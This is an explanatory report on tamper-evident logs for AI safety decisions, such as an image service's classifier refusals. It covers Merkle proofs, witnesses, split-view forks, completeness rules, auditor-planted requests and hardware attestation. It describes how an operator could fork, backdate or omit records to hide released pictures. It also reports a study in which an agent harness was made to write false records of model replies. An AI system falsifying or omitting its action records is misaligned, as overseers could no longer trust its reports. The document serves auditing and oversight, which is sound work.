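1. Hash record 3 to get L3.
2. Hash L3 and L4 together to get H34.
3. Hash H12 and H34 together to get H1234.
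4. Hash H1234 and H5678 together to get a root, and compare it with the root in the tree head.

The record's position determines which hash goes on the left at each step, so the proof also confirms that this is the third of eight records. If the operator has changed the record, L3 will be different. The operator would then need other hashes that lead to the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Crosby and Wallach call this kind of proof a membership proof.

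### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof ties a record to one tree head, but it doesn't show whether the operator has since rewritten the log and signed a new head. To rule that out, the auditor compares two heads using a consistency proof, which Crosby and Wallach call an incremental proof.

Suppose the auditor saved a tree head when the log had six records, and it now has eight. The old root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The new root is the hash of H1234 and H5678. The operator again works down from the top:

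- Records 1 to 4 are in both logs, so the proof needs H1234.
- On the right, records 5 and 6 are old, and records 7 and 8 are new. The proof needs H56 for the old pair and H78 for the new pair.

The auditor uses these three hashes twice:

1. Hash H1234 and H56 together, and compare the result with the old root.
2. Hash H56 and H78 together to get H5678. Then hash H1234 and H5678 together, and compare the result with the new root.

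If both comparisons succeed, both trees contain the same H1234 and H56, so the auditor can confirm, without seeing any records, that the first six have not changed.

Now suppose the engineer changed the score in record 2 after the first head and before the second, then rebuilt the tree, which gave H1234 a new value. If the operator sends the old value, the auditor's second comparison fails, and if it sends the new one, the first comparison fails. The auditor would also detect the deletion of the newest records, because the new head would have a lower record count than the saved one.

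The proof is sometimes shorter. If the auditor's old head covered four records, its root was H1234, and the operator needs to send only H5678. An old head covering three records would need four hashes: L3, L4, H12 and H5678. Under RFC 9162, the proof has at most one more hash than the tree has levels.

All this depends on the auditor having an old head to compare, because anyone who controls the whole store can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) describes a tree-based log of AI agents' actions and tests it by editing the third of five records directly in the database. After the edit, the old inclusion proof no longer worked against the original root. But Zhang explicitly excludes an attacker with full control of the computer, who could rebuild the tree and present a new root. Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody can detect tampering in a log that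 nobody examines. An operator who knows that no one will ever check a particular head can tamper with the records under it undetected.

### The size of the proofs

Doubling the log adds one level to the tree, which adds one hash to an inclusion proof. Zhang measured 4 hashes for a log of 10 entries, 10 hashes for 1,000 entries and 14 for 10,000. A log of a billion records needs about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion. At 32 bytes each, that comes to 960 bytes. A consistency proof for a log that size would need at most 31 hashes.

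A log could realistically reach a billion entries. At the rate Grok posted images during the scandal, recording an ATTEMPT and a GENERATE for each image would produce that many in less than three years.

With a plain chain, an auditor connecting one record to the latest hash has to replay every entry in between. For a random record in a log of a billion, that means half a billion steps on average. Even if the operator sent only one 32-byte hash for each of those entries, the auditor would have to download about 16 gigabytes. Crosby and Wallach reported that, for a log of 80 million events, their prototype returned a complete proof of about 3 kilobytes, while a chain would have needed about 800 megabytes.

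### Searching without omissions

An investigator often wants every record of a certain kind. After the threshold change in the last section's example, that might be every released picture that scored 0.75 or more. An operator could provide nine genuine records and leave out the tenth, and each of the nine would still have a valid inclusion proof.

Crosby and Wallach's tree can deal with this if every node also stores a summary of the records beneath it. In their banking example, the summary is the largest transaction. For a safety log, it could be the highest score of any released picture. Each parent node's hash covers its children's summaries, so the operator cannot change them later without changing the root hash.

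Suppose the highest score among the released pictures in records 1 to 4 is 0.49, and record 7 is a released picture with a score of 0.79. The operator sends H1234 with its summary, leaves that branch closed, and opens the other branch as far as record 7. The auditor recomputes the root and confirms that no closed branch has a summary of 0.75 or more, so nothing is missing from the answer.

The operator could write a false summary from the start, and the auditor would discover it only by opening that branch and comparing the summary with the records, so random checks are still necessary. The operator also has to choose the summaries when it creates the log, which is hard because nobody yet knows what future investigators will ask. The tree in RFC 9162 has no such summaries.

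### When to use a chain and when to use a tree

Crosby and Wallach consider a chain feasible only when there are few events, or when every auditor already receives all of them. A log of threshold changes and approvals meets the first condition because it might gain only a few entries a week, and an auditor can replay years of it in moments. A chain is also enough when a regulator takes a complete copy of the decision log every month, since the regulator has to read the whole file anyway. Programmers can write a chain in a few lines and are less likely to get it wrong.

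A tree is worth the extra work when the log is large and different people need to check different parts of it. For example, many users might each want to confirm a single decision, while an auditor samples a few hundred records and asks for a daily consistency proof. With a chain, each of them would have to process every entry in between, including entries about other people.

An inclusion proof reveals a little about neighbouring records. The proof for record 3 includes L4, the hash of record 4, so the operator should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, as it would to keep a threshold secret.

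Zhang chose a tree for its short proofs, but the version of the software Zhang tested loads every stored hash each time it adds an entry. Zhang had to give up on a test with 100,000 entries, far fewer than a busy image service would log in a day. Better storage code could fix this fault in the program, but a chain is simpler and offers fewer chances to make such a mistake.

Some designs use both a hash chain and Merkle trees. *Mandato* (2026), which enforces signed limits on what AI agents may do, chains every decision as it happens and periodically builds a Merkle tree over a batch of records. The software writing the log needs only the latest hash to add a record, and an auditor can check one decision against the root of its batch with a short proof.

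## How outside witnesses reveal a rewritten log

An operator that holds every record and the signing key can rebuild its whole log after an incident and sign a new tree head. It can also keep two logs from the start and show each to a different audience, which is called a split view. Outsiders can detect either only if they hold evidence the operator cannot replace.

### Two histories of request 4711

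In the last section's example, the classifier scored request 4711 at 0.94 and the service released the picture anyway. The customer has the picture, so the operator cannot tell the customer that it blocked the request. The regulator has never seen the picture. The operator therefore keeps two trees that differ in one record (the hashes are invented):

| | Shown to the customer | Shown to the regulator |
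|---|---|---|
| Record 2 | request 4711, score 0.94, allow | request 4711, score 0.94, block |
| Root over eight records | 3fa8… | c71d… |
| Operator's signature | valid | valid |
| Inclusion proof for record 2 | valid | valid |

A month later both trees have grown, and the operator sends each party a consistency proof. Both proofs pass because the operator has only added records to each tree. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), a draft standard for logs that companies keep themselves, warns that a forked log can pass this test on each branch. Neither the customer nor the regulator can discover the fraud alone.

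### Receipts and shared tree heads

The customer could keep a receipt, which is a statement signed by the operator that the log accepted the record. If the regulator's copy of the record is different, the customer can produce the receipt, and the operator's signature is evidence against the operator that doesn't depend on trusting the customer. But a receipt protects a record only if somebody keeps it and comes forward. A user who had Grok make an image of a colleague undressed has no reason to hand over the receipt, and the colleague never received one.

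A receipt can also be only a promise to add an entry soon, as it is in Certificate Transparency. Educated Guesswork explains that waiting for the log to update its tree could have taken up to 24 hours, too long for a website that urgently needed to replace an expired certificate. Logs have broken this promise at least six times, according to Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*. He recommends that a log send no receipt until it has signed and stored a tree head covering the entry.

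The customer and the regulator could also compare tree heads. If both heads cover eight records but have different roots, the operator's two signatures prove that it showed them different logs. If one head is newer, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two, which it cannot produce. They don't need to trust each other or share any records.

This check exposed a fault in a certificate log in November 2020. In *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, Ayer (2020) compared two of the log's signed tree heads (STHs), one covering 228,935 entries and the other 455,962, and the consistency proof failed. When the log's operator asked how he had found the problem, Ayer posted the command so that anyone could repeat the test.

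Comparing heads reveals a rewritten log only if people who were shown different versions are in contact. An operator that knows which customers talk to the regulator can show them and the regulator one version, and show other customers another.

### Witnesses

A witness makes this comparison on everyone's behalf:

1. The operator sends the witness its new tree head, with a consistency proof from the last head that the witness signed.
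2. The witness checks the proof against its stored copy of that head.
3. If the proof holds, the witness countersigns the new head and stores it in place of the old one.
4. Customers and regulators reject any head that has too few countersignatures.

If an operator shows a customer one version of the log and a regulator a conflicting one, an honest witness that has signed the customer's version cannot sign the regulator's, because no valid proof can show that one extends the other. The witness stores one small head per log and never sees a record. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* adds witnesses to a public directory of encryption keys and reports a delay of less than a second. Mih's draft requires a witness to treat a failed proof as evidence of tampering rather than as an error to retry. The draft does not count witnesses that the operator runs itself.

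Valsorda's directory requires countersignatures from two of three witnesses. Any two pairs of witnesses share a member, so a split view would need at least one dishonest witness to sign both versions. Requiring three of ten keeps the service running when several witnesses are offline, but it is much weaker. Even if all ten were honest, the operator could get one version signed by three witnesses and the other by the remaining seven. Valsorda's remedy is to periodically show at least eight countersignatures to the monitors, the people who read the whole log. Eight and three add up to more than ten, so at least one witness must have signed for both audiences.

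An operator could also hide embarrassing records by showing a regulator an old, genuine head that predates them. Valsorda's first version allowed this, and he fixed it by checking the time on the witnesses' countersignatures.

### Timestamps and blockchains

A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the current time. If the operator had each day's tree head stamped, it could not create a new version of the log in March and backdate it to December without the authority's help. But the authority does not compare tree heads, so it would stamp both versions of a split view on the same day.

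Publishing tree heads on a public blockchain, known as anchoring, puts them where everyone can see the same entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* does this for the actions of AI agents. Its records include which guardrails evaluated an action, whether they allowed, denied or escalated it, and which policy version applied. The software chains the records and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, or epoch, of 100. It then combines the tree's root, Mₜ, with the previous epoch's result:

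Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁)

Only the 32-byte value Rₜ and a pointer to its predecessor go on the blockchain. If someone deletes a whole epoch, the next epoch's pointer no longer matches anything.

In tests on a log of 10,000 simulated events, the hash chain missed tampering with the final event, as hash chains usually do, but the Merkle trees detected it. Neither detected a fork, a second history that branches off from the first, but anchoring exposed the fork at all ten positions tested. A forked epoch always has a different root from the published one, so this result confirms that the software works but is little evidence of how often forks would be caught in practice. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain text log. Closing an epoch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the blockchain transaction.

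The paper argues that, of the options it compares, only a blockchain works when the parties have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. The parties still have to know which blockchain account is the operator's, and the paper relies on the operator to announce this, for example in a signed notice. An operator that named one account to the customer and another to the regulator could again show each a different log. The paper accepts that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. A regulator with the power to name the witnesses therefore has little need for a blockchain.

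### A refusal's path through SCITT

The SCITT standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), gives these pieces common names and formats. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues wrote it with software suppliers in mind, but their design works for any signed statement. The issuer signs the statement, and the transparency service is the log that accepts it and returns a receipt.

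Kamimura's refusal records would use it as follows. When the dental floss request arrives:

1. The image service, as issuer, signs the ATTEMPT, which makes it a signed statement.
2. The transparency service verifies the signature and applies its registration policy. Kamimura suggests checking that the required fields are present and the time is plausible.
3. The transparency service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof.
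4. When the output classifier blocks the picture, the image service signs and registers the DENY in the same way.

An auditor later needs the two statements and their two receipts, and can check the receipts without contacting the transparency service.

The transparency service must also log its own registration policy, so an auditor can see which rules applied on a given day. If a record is too sensitive to send, the issuer can register a hash of it instead.

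A dishonest transparency service can still keep two logs. RFC 9943 forbids this, but it only requires receipts to support inclusion proofs and makes consistency proofs optional. Kamimura recommends exchanging tree heads, registering with several services, or anchoring.

Mih objects that a company producing thousands of records a day will not accept the cost and delay of registering each one. In Mih's design, the company keeps the records and registers only its tree heads. The drawback is that the witness has no copy of record 4711 to produce if the company says it has lost the record, whereas a transparency service that stores full statements would have one.

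The volume of records looks manageable. Certificate Transparency logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013, according to the project's website. At its busiest rate, Grok would take about seven years to generate that many records. RFC 9943 also allows a service to register statements in batches.

### What certificate logs have shown

Certificate Transparency works partly because many people have a reason to read the logs. Website owners look for certificates they never requested, and browser makers and academics study the rest. A log of private AI requests would have far fewer readers.

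Failures of Certificate Transparency logs have mostly been accidents. Ayer, who runs an independent monitor, counted 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. He traced one to a security compromise and none to a dishonest operator. In a summary of the talk where he presented this count, Ayer writes that checks designed to catch malicious logs have in practice caught innocent mistakes.

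Four of the fatal cases involved inconsistent tree heads, the same evidence a split view would leave. In 2016, an operator reused a log's key for a test log. A 2017 case, described in *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (2017), followed an outage at the log's storage provider. In 2020, an operator caused the other two by connecting a test log to a live log's data store.

Outside witnesses can catch even tiny faults in a log. In June 2021, Google's monitoring and several outsiders detected a problem in a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. A single bit had flipped in the hash of one entry, more than 65 million entries into the log. Chrome retired the log. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, explains that a repair would have required new data matching the damaged hash, which nobody knows how to find.

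Copies held elsewhere can also help reveal errors. Google mirrored a log run by Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, and detected errors within 90 minutes of the start of maintenance work in December 2021, according to the incident report *Oak 2022*. Such faults still occur with newer software. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) records the retirement of a log in which a bug had put wrong data at two entries.

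An AI company's log would probably break by accident at some point too, and outsiders could not easily tell the accident from tampering. A dishonest company could also claim that tampering was an accident. On the web, different organisations run many logs, so browsers can drop a broken one. A company with a single decision log has no fallback, so it has good reason to register records with two services. Ayer estimates that better engineering would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. He recommends storing the tree head before sending a receipt, keeping the data in simple files instead of a database, and using software that detects reused keys.

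Google (2026) plans a new type of certificate that an authority cannot issue without recording it in a public log, and is testing it with the internet company Cloudflare. The rules for a wider test, *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, require countersignatures from mirrors. Each participating authority must run a mirror that the others can use, so competitors will hold copies of one another's logs.

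Public witnesses are less mature. The Witness Network, which Valsorda used, maintains a shared list of logs that participating witnesses pick up automatically. In 2026 Google offered witnesses for development and staging, the last stage of testing before full service, and was still preparing a production one. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a staging witness that had handled 50,000 logs in a load test, but IPng's production witness had no launch date. *The Navigli Staging Witness*, from Valsorda's organisation Geomys, warns users to expect bugs. An AI company could try these services now, but it would need firmer commitments before relying on them for its safety log.

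### How long recent records stay open to change

Witnesses protect only the records covered by a head they have signed. Suppose they sign one head at 14:00 and the next at 15:00. At 14:10, the system releases a picture that scored 0.79, although the threshold for blocking is 0.75. After a complaint arrives at 14:40, an engineer changes the threshold in the record to 0.80, which makes the release look correct. The 15:00 head then covers the false record, and every later check passes.

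Mih calculates this window as the interval between heads plus the time the witness takes to respond. The operator must declare a maximum interval in advance, so that a company in trouble can't postpone the next head without the delay being a warning sign. Kamimura suggests registering records daily for voluntary logging, within minutes for regulated companies, and within seconds where the stakes are highest. With daily heads, a company that learned of a scandal at noon could still rewrite that morning's entries. At Grok's peak, a daily head would have left the records of up to 490,000 images open to change.

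*Agent Flight Recorder* estimates what shorter intervals cost on a blockchain. The figures below are for 100,000 events arriving at one per second and combine measurements on a test network with assumed fees.

| Events per anchor | Time open to change | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
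| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The cost depends on the number of anchors rather than the number of records, so a busy service can save money by anchoring at fixed intervals. At these prices, one anchor a minute would cost about $3.30 a day on the cheaper network and nearly $10,000 a day on Ethereum itself. Public witnesses are free, and Valsorda registered his directory for 1,440 requests a day, or one a minute. A minute is too short for a company to receive a complaint, consult its lawyers and edit the record, although a program could alter entries automatically before the next head.

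## How missing records are caught, and what writing every record costs

Witnesses can expose a change to a record only if the operator wrote the record, so the simplest way to hide a bad decision is never to log it. Servers also lose records by accident when they crash or run short of capacity. Preventing that slows the operator's system somewhat and takes some disk space.

### Counting requests against outcomes

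Kamimura's draft deals with missing records through a completeness rule: every ATTEMPT must get exactly one outcome, a DENY, a GENERATE or an ERROR. Once all requests from a period have finished, the totals must agree:

ATTEMPTs = DENYs + GENERATEs + ERRORs

The service has to write the ATTEMPT before any safety check, so it records the request before anyone can know whether the result will be embarrassing. The table shows a hypothetical hour in which the service handled 1,000 requests, and one produced a picture the operator would like to hide.

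| What the operator does | ATTEMPT | DENY | GENERATE | ERROR | Total outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs everything | 1,000 | 120 | 871 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Leaves out the GENERATE | 1,000 | 120 | 870 | 9 | 999 |
| Removes the ATTEMPT as well | 999 | 120 | 870 | 9 | 999 |
| Never logs the request | 999 | 120 | 870 | 9 | 999 |

An auditor notices the second case because there is one fewer outcome than ATTEMPTs, and can match IDs to find the ATTEMPT without an outcome. Matching IDs is safer than comparing totals, because the totals would still agree if one ATTEMPT had no outcome and another had two. In the last two cases, the ATTEMPTs and outcomes match, so the log looks the same as a complete log of an hour with 999 requests.

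Kamimura acknowledges both gaps. Removing the pair breaks the next consistency proof if a witness has already signed a tree head that covers it, but the log contains no evidence of a request that the service never recorded. An earlier version of the draft said that writing the ATTEMPT first "prevents" selective logging. Version 04 claims only that it makes selective logging detectable among the ATTEMPTs that the operator registered.

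The order of writing also gives little protection if the operator can delay registering both entries. With daily registration, a program could wait for each outcome and discard the ATTEMPT and GENERATE for every released picture that scored above 0.75. The service could prevent this by registering each ATTEMPT with an outside log and waiting for the receipt before running the model, but it could still run the model without writing an ATTEMPT.

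An ATTEMPT may have no matching outcome because the request is still in progress, and a busy service always has some of these. If each picture took ten seconds at Grok's peak rate, between 50 and 60 ATTEMPTs would be waiting for an outcome at any moment. The auditor needs a deadline after which a missing outcome counts as a fault, and Kamimura recommends that operators document how long outcomes may take. The transparency service does not check that every ATTEMPT has an outcome, so someone else has to.

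### Why a log cannot prove that it is complete

Better cryptography cannot close the remaining gap. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this for a company that writes its own log, may leave entries out, but never invents any. Applied to an image service, the argument runs as follows:

1. On one possible day, the service handles two requests, follows its policy on both and logs both.
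2. On another possible day, it handles the same two requests and a third, for which it releases a forbidden picture. It doesn't log the third.
3. The two days leave identical logs, with the same signatures, hash chain and tree heads.
4. Any checking method that uses only the log must therefore give the same verdict for both days. If the verdict is that every release followed the policy, it is wrong about the second day. If the verdict is that some release broke the policy, it is wrong about the first.

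A method that never makes a mistake can only return "undecidable" for this question. To settle it, the auditor needs a record from someone else that would differ between the two days.

Kamimura (2026) is more optimistic in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, a companion draft from July, which lists completeness checks using Merkle proofs among its defences against operators who omit unfavourable records. Those proofs protect entries already in the log, but by Zhao's argument they cannot show that every record was logged.

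Finding a gap in a log is easier than showing that the log has none. In a teaching example that Zhao invented, an AI agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The log may have lost an entry, the agent may have sent an email by an unlogged route, or a person may have used the account. The auditor needs another record to establish who sent the fourth email.

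### Sequence numbers, receipts and second logs

Numbering requests can make a missing record visible as a gap in the sequence. The gateway in front of the service, or another point that every request passes before logging, has to assign the numbers. If the logging software assigns a number only when it writes a record, the numbers will run 1, 2, 3 without a gap even when records are missing.

*HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording AI agents, puts recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and handovers of tasks. Each recorder numbers everything that passes through its channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers. This method can't detect actions that go through a channel without a recorder. The design keeps the recorders' signing keys in secure hardware. Otherwise, an AI company would control the recorders as fully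 as it controls its log.

Receipts help only if someone acts when one is missing, because an operator that doesn't log a decision won't issue a receipt for it either. A business customer could have its software reject any answer without a receipt, and could later demand the matching record and its inclusion proof.

A search can return incomplete results even when the log is complete. Summaries stored in a Merkle tree are one defence. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for receipts issued by the services that AI agents use, offers two others: downloading the whole log and searching it locally, or submitting each receipt to several independent logs and searching them all, so that one dishonest log operator cannot hide it.

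The best evidence for keeping a second log comes from coding agents. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harness, the software that runs an agent and normally writes the only record of what it did. They gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a second log, which a separate process kept outside the harness, exposed the false record each time.

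In a harder test, Dai and colleagues altered records from runs they had not used to write their comparison rules, and the comparison found 43 of 44 omissions. It also found a fault they had not planted in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection occurred in 19 of 28 runs in one set, but the saved records looked complete.

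These tests assume that whoever runs the second log is honest. To check this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched their log exactly. A large AI company is often both the operator and the model provider, so its records would not be an independent check. Business customers may keep their own copies of requests and answers, but for a private consumer app, the only other copies are likely to be on users' devices.

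### Requests planted by an auditor

If there is no second log, an auditor can create a small one by sending requests through ordinary accounts without telling the operator and keeping a copy of each. The auditor later checks whether the operator's log has a record of every request.

Say the operator omits a share f of its records at random. Each planted request then has a probability of 1−f of appearing in the log. The probability that all k planted requests appear is (1−f)^k, so the probability that at least one is missing is:

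1 − (1−f)^k

If the operator omits 1% of records and the auditor plants 300 requests, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Smaller gaps are much harder to find:

| Share of records omitted | Chance that 300 requests reveal it | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

Reuters' reporters sent Grok 98 test requests in two rounds. If xAI had kept a public log and omitted 1% of its records at random, those requests would have had a 63% chance of revealing the omission. If xAI had omitted only 0.01%, it could still have hidden about 49 images a day at Grok's peak, and even 300 test requests would probably not have revealed any omission.

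The same calculation applies in cloud storage, where a customer can check a few random blocks of a file to see whether the storage company still has it. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese and colleagues (2011) note that such spot checks work poorly when only a few blocks are damaged. They add redundant data so the customer can repair small losses. An auditor cannot use this for decision records because nobody can reconstruct a decision the service never logged.

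The formula assumes that planted requests look ordinary. An operator that recognises the auditor can log all of those requests and omit others. New accounts, a shared network address or 300 similar prompts in one afternoon could reveal the auditor, so the requests should come from established accounts over several weeks.

It also assumes that omissions are random, but a dishonest operator would choose what to omit. If the operator drops only the records of sexualised pictures that got past the filter, an auditor who sends 300 requests for sunsets will find nothing missing. A few requests for a picture of a person dressed in dental floss might expose the omissions, if the service grants them. The auditor therefore has to send the kind of request that the operator would want to hide, using photographs of people who have agreed, as the Reuters reporters did. Auditors can't test for child abuse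 images this way, because the request could itself be a crime.

Under Kamimura's draft, an auditor would hash each planted prompt and look for the hash among the ATTEMPTs. Each prompt must be unique so that another user's identical request isn't mistaken for it. Asking the operator for the records one by one would reveal which accounts belong to the auditor. A safer method is to wait until witnesses have signed a tree head for the period, then download all the prompt hashes and search them privately. For 100 million requests, the download would be about 3.2 gigabytes.

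If three of 300 planted requests are missing from the log, the operator is probably losing about 1% of such records, but the auditor can't yet tell whether the cause is concealment or a software fault. The gaps suggest an accident if they all fall within one ten-minute outage, but they are much more suspicious if they coincide with released pictures of real people.

### Answering before the record is safe

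A service can also lose a record it has just written. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory and moves it to disk a little later. A power failure before then erases the data. To avoid this, the program can force the data to disk and wait for confirmation before it continues.

Beshane shows that a service cannot avoid that wait if it must guarantee that every record survives a crash. If the service sends its answer before the record is on disk, the user briefly has the answer while the record exists only in memory, and a crash at that moment destroys the record. A background queue makes the service faster but doesn't remove this risk.

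Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (August 2026), lets the operator choose between speed and that guarantee. For each request, it does the following:

1. It applies the policy and takes the next sequence number.
2. It adds the decision record to the log.
3. In the safer modes, it forces the record to disk and waits for confirmation.
4. It signs a receipt that states whether the record is safely on disk, and returns the receipt with the decision.

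If a write fails, the prototype stops instead of skipping to the next record number. After a restart, it discards a half-written final record but will not open a log with a gap in its numbering. Opening, reading and sorting a log of 100,000 records takes just under a second.

Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer, with four worker threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| Mode | Requests per second | Median time per request |
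|---|---|---|
| Policy check without a record | 1,717,597 | 0.9 microseconds |
| Record left in memory ("buffered") | 27,193 | 141.9 microseconds |
| Record's data forced to disk | 240 | 16.0 milliseconds |
| Data and file details forced to disk | 244 | 16.0 milliseconds |

Forcing each record to disk made the system more than 100 times slower. Adding workers did not help, because they all had to wait for a single lock that keeps the records in order. The system handled about 243 requests per second with one, four or eight workers, while the median time per request rose from 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds. With four workers, most of the 16 milliseconds was therefore spent waiting for the lock.

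Even the slow modes would be fast enough for many services. Logging an ATTEMPT and a GENERATE for every image that Grok posted at its peak would produce between 11 and 12 records per second, about a twentieth of the prototype's rate. The delay would also be short compared with the time it takes to generate an image. The service could write the ATTEMPT to disk while the model is working, so the user would wait only for the outcome record.

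The test covers much less than a real service, because Beshane used one computer and did not measure network delays or test a failure of the whole machine. Other disks may give different results. The operator can still suppress records before the prototype seals them into a signed batch, bypass the prototype, or restore an old copy of the whole log. Beshane also discloses that an earlier paper on RuntimeGuard-AI reported performance that its published software did not reproduce, which led Beshane to rebuild the system.

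### Writing in batches

A busier service can force records to disk in groups and still release no answer before its record is safe. It collects the records that arrive within, say, 10 milliseconds, writes them together, and releases their answers after a single confirmation, so it waits once per group instead of once per record.

At 100 million records a day, a service writes an average of 1,157 per second. Forcing each one to disk separately would take five machines like Beshane's. If the service instead wrote a batch every 10 milliseconds, it would write about 12 records at a time and force data to disk 100 times per second. One such machine could probably do that, though Beshane did not test this arrangement. Batching would delay each answer by up to 10 milliseconds until its batch closed, and the disk write would add roughly 4 more.

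The prototype does use batches to build a signed Merkle tree over records already in the log. Sealing 100,000 records this way took 97 milliseconds, or about one microsecond each, and no user has to wait for it.

Other measurements confirm that the cryptography takes little time. In Nakrani's tests of AuditWeave, adding an event to the hash chain took 22.42 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for a plain list. This allows about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. The comparison is with a list in memory, so these figures do not include forced writes to disk. The time per event rose from about 27 microseconds in a log of 100 events to 39 in one of 100,000, although Nakrani describes it as effectively constant.

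### Records lost when the system is busy

A logging system that cannot keep up may drop records, probably at the moments an investigator most wants to see. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, measured such losses with their own system, Nitro, and several others. (This is Rui Zhao; Yue Zhao wrote the completeness proof above.) The systems log every request that programs make to a computer's operating system, such as opening a file. These requests can be far more frequent than classifier decisions. In seven stress tests, the losses were:

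| System | Records lost |
|---|---|
| QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system | 31–98% |
| eAudit, without tamper protection | 0–5% |
| eAudit with cryptographic tags added | 10–52% |
| Nitro | 0–2.2% |

The results for eAudit show what can happen when engineers add cryptography to a logger that wasn't designed for it. Nitro avoids most of the loss by having each processor core sign its own records, so the cores do not queue for a shared key, and by moving records out of memory less often, at intervals of 200 milliseconds and one second. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on everyday workloads. It signs each record immediately, so an intruder cannot change the records still in memory without detection, but a power failure could destroy about a second's worth of them.

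Kamimura's completeness rule is good at exposing this sort of accidental loss. If a logger dropped 2% of records independently of one another, about 3.9% of requests would have an ATTEMPT without an outcome or an outcome without an ATTEMPT, and only 0.04% would lose both records. Real losses come in bursts, however, so more requests would lose both.

A faster version, Nitro-R, discards repeated events before signing them, which cut the log by 88% in the stress tests. Zhao and colleagues recommend it for uses such as internal testing, where a precise log matters less. It would be a poor choice for safety decisions. If a user sends the same forbidden request ten times in a second, the log should include all ten requests, but Nitro-R would discard the repeats.

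### How much space the records need

At 500 bytes each, 100 million decision records a day take up 50 gigabytes, or about 18 terabytes a year, which would fit on one large hard drive. The hashes of a Merkle tree over those records add about 6.4 gigabytes a day.

The 500-byte estimate seems realistic. Two records of that size per request would take 1,000 bytes. *CascadeLedger* (2026), an auditing system for services that pass a request through several language models, wrote an average of 4.31 events and 1,168 bytes per request, not counting the text of the answers. Its recorder added a median of 0.24 milliseconds to each request.

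The 100 million records cover 50 million requests if each request has an ATTEMPT and an outcome. Writing five records for each of those requests, enough to give each classifier and monitor its own entry, would take 125 gigabytes a day. A service with a billion requests a day and two records per request would need a terabyte a day. It would also write about 23,000 records per second, which is close to the limit of Beshane's prototype even when the prototype doesn't force writes to disk.

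A second log also takes up space. Dai and colleagues found that theirs had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the second log kept every version.

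## Whether the record shows what the classifier really did

Suppose a regulator opens the record of a released picture and reads "image-safety 3.2, score 0.49, threshold 0.80, allow." The hash chain is intact, witnesses have signed the tree head, and the ATTEMPT has exactly one outcome. The chain and signatures are evidence that nobody has changed the entry since the witnesses signed, but not that image-safety 3.2 gave this picture 0.49 or that the picture was acceptable. A line of code that writes 0.49 for every picture without calling a classifier would have produced an equally valid entry.

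Outsiders can check where the score came from in three ways. The classifier can run on hardware that signs a statement about the program, the operator can supply a mathematical proof of the calculation, or an auditor can repeat the calculation. Somebody still has to look at the picture to judge whether it was acceptable.

### How secure hardware vouches for a program

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called an enclave, that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement about which program is inside, which is an attestation. For an image classifier, the procedure could work like this:

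1. The operator loads the classifier and the code around it into the enclave. The hardware hashes everything it loads, and this hash is the measurement.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number, or nonce, so that the operator cannot reply with an old attestation.
3. The classifier scores the picture. The program hashes the picture together with the decision record.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, the nonce and the program's hash, using a key that the operator cannot extract.
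5. The auditor checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate, compares the measurement with the expected one, checks the nonce, and recomputes the hash of the picture and record.

In a live service, no auditor is waiting to send a nonce for each request. The program could use the latest witnessed tree head instead, since nobody could have known it in advance.

The measurement is only a number, so the auditor has to know which program it identifies. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that attestation identifies code without showing that the code is harmless. The measurement is useful only if the auditor can trace it to source code that someone has inspected and that always compiles to the same program. They also warn that an operator may restore an enclave's old saved data. An operator could similarly restart an older, more permissive classifier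 whose measurement would still be genuine, so the auditor needs the log of configuration changes to know which version should have been running.

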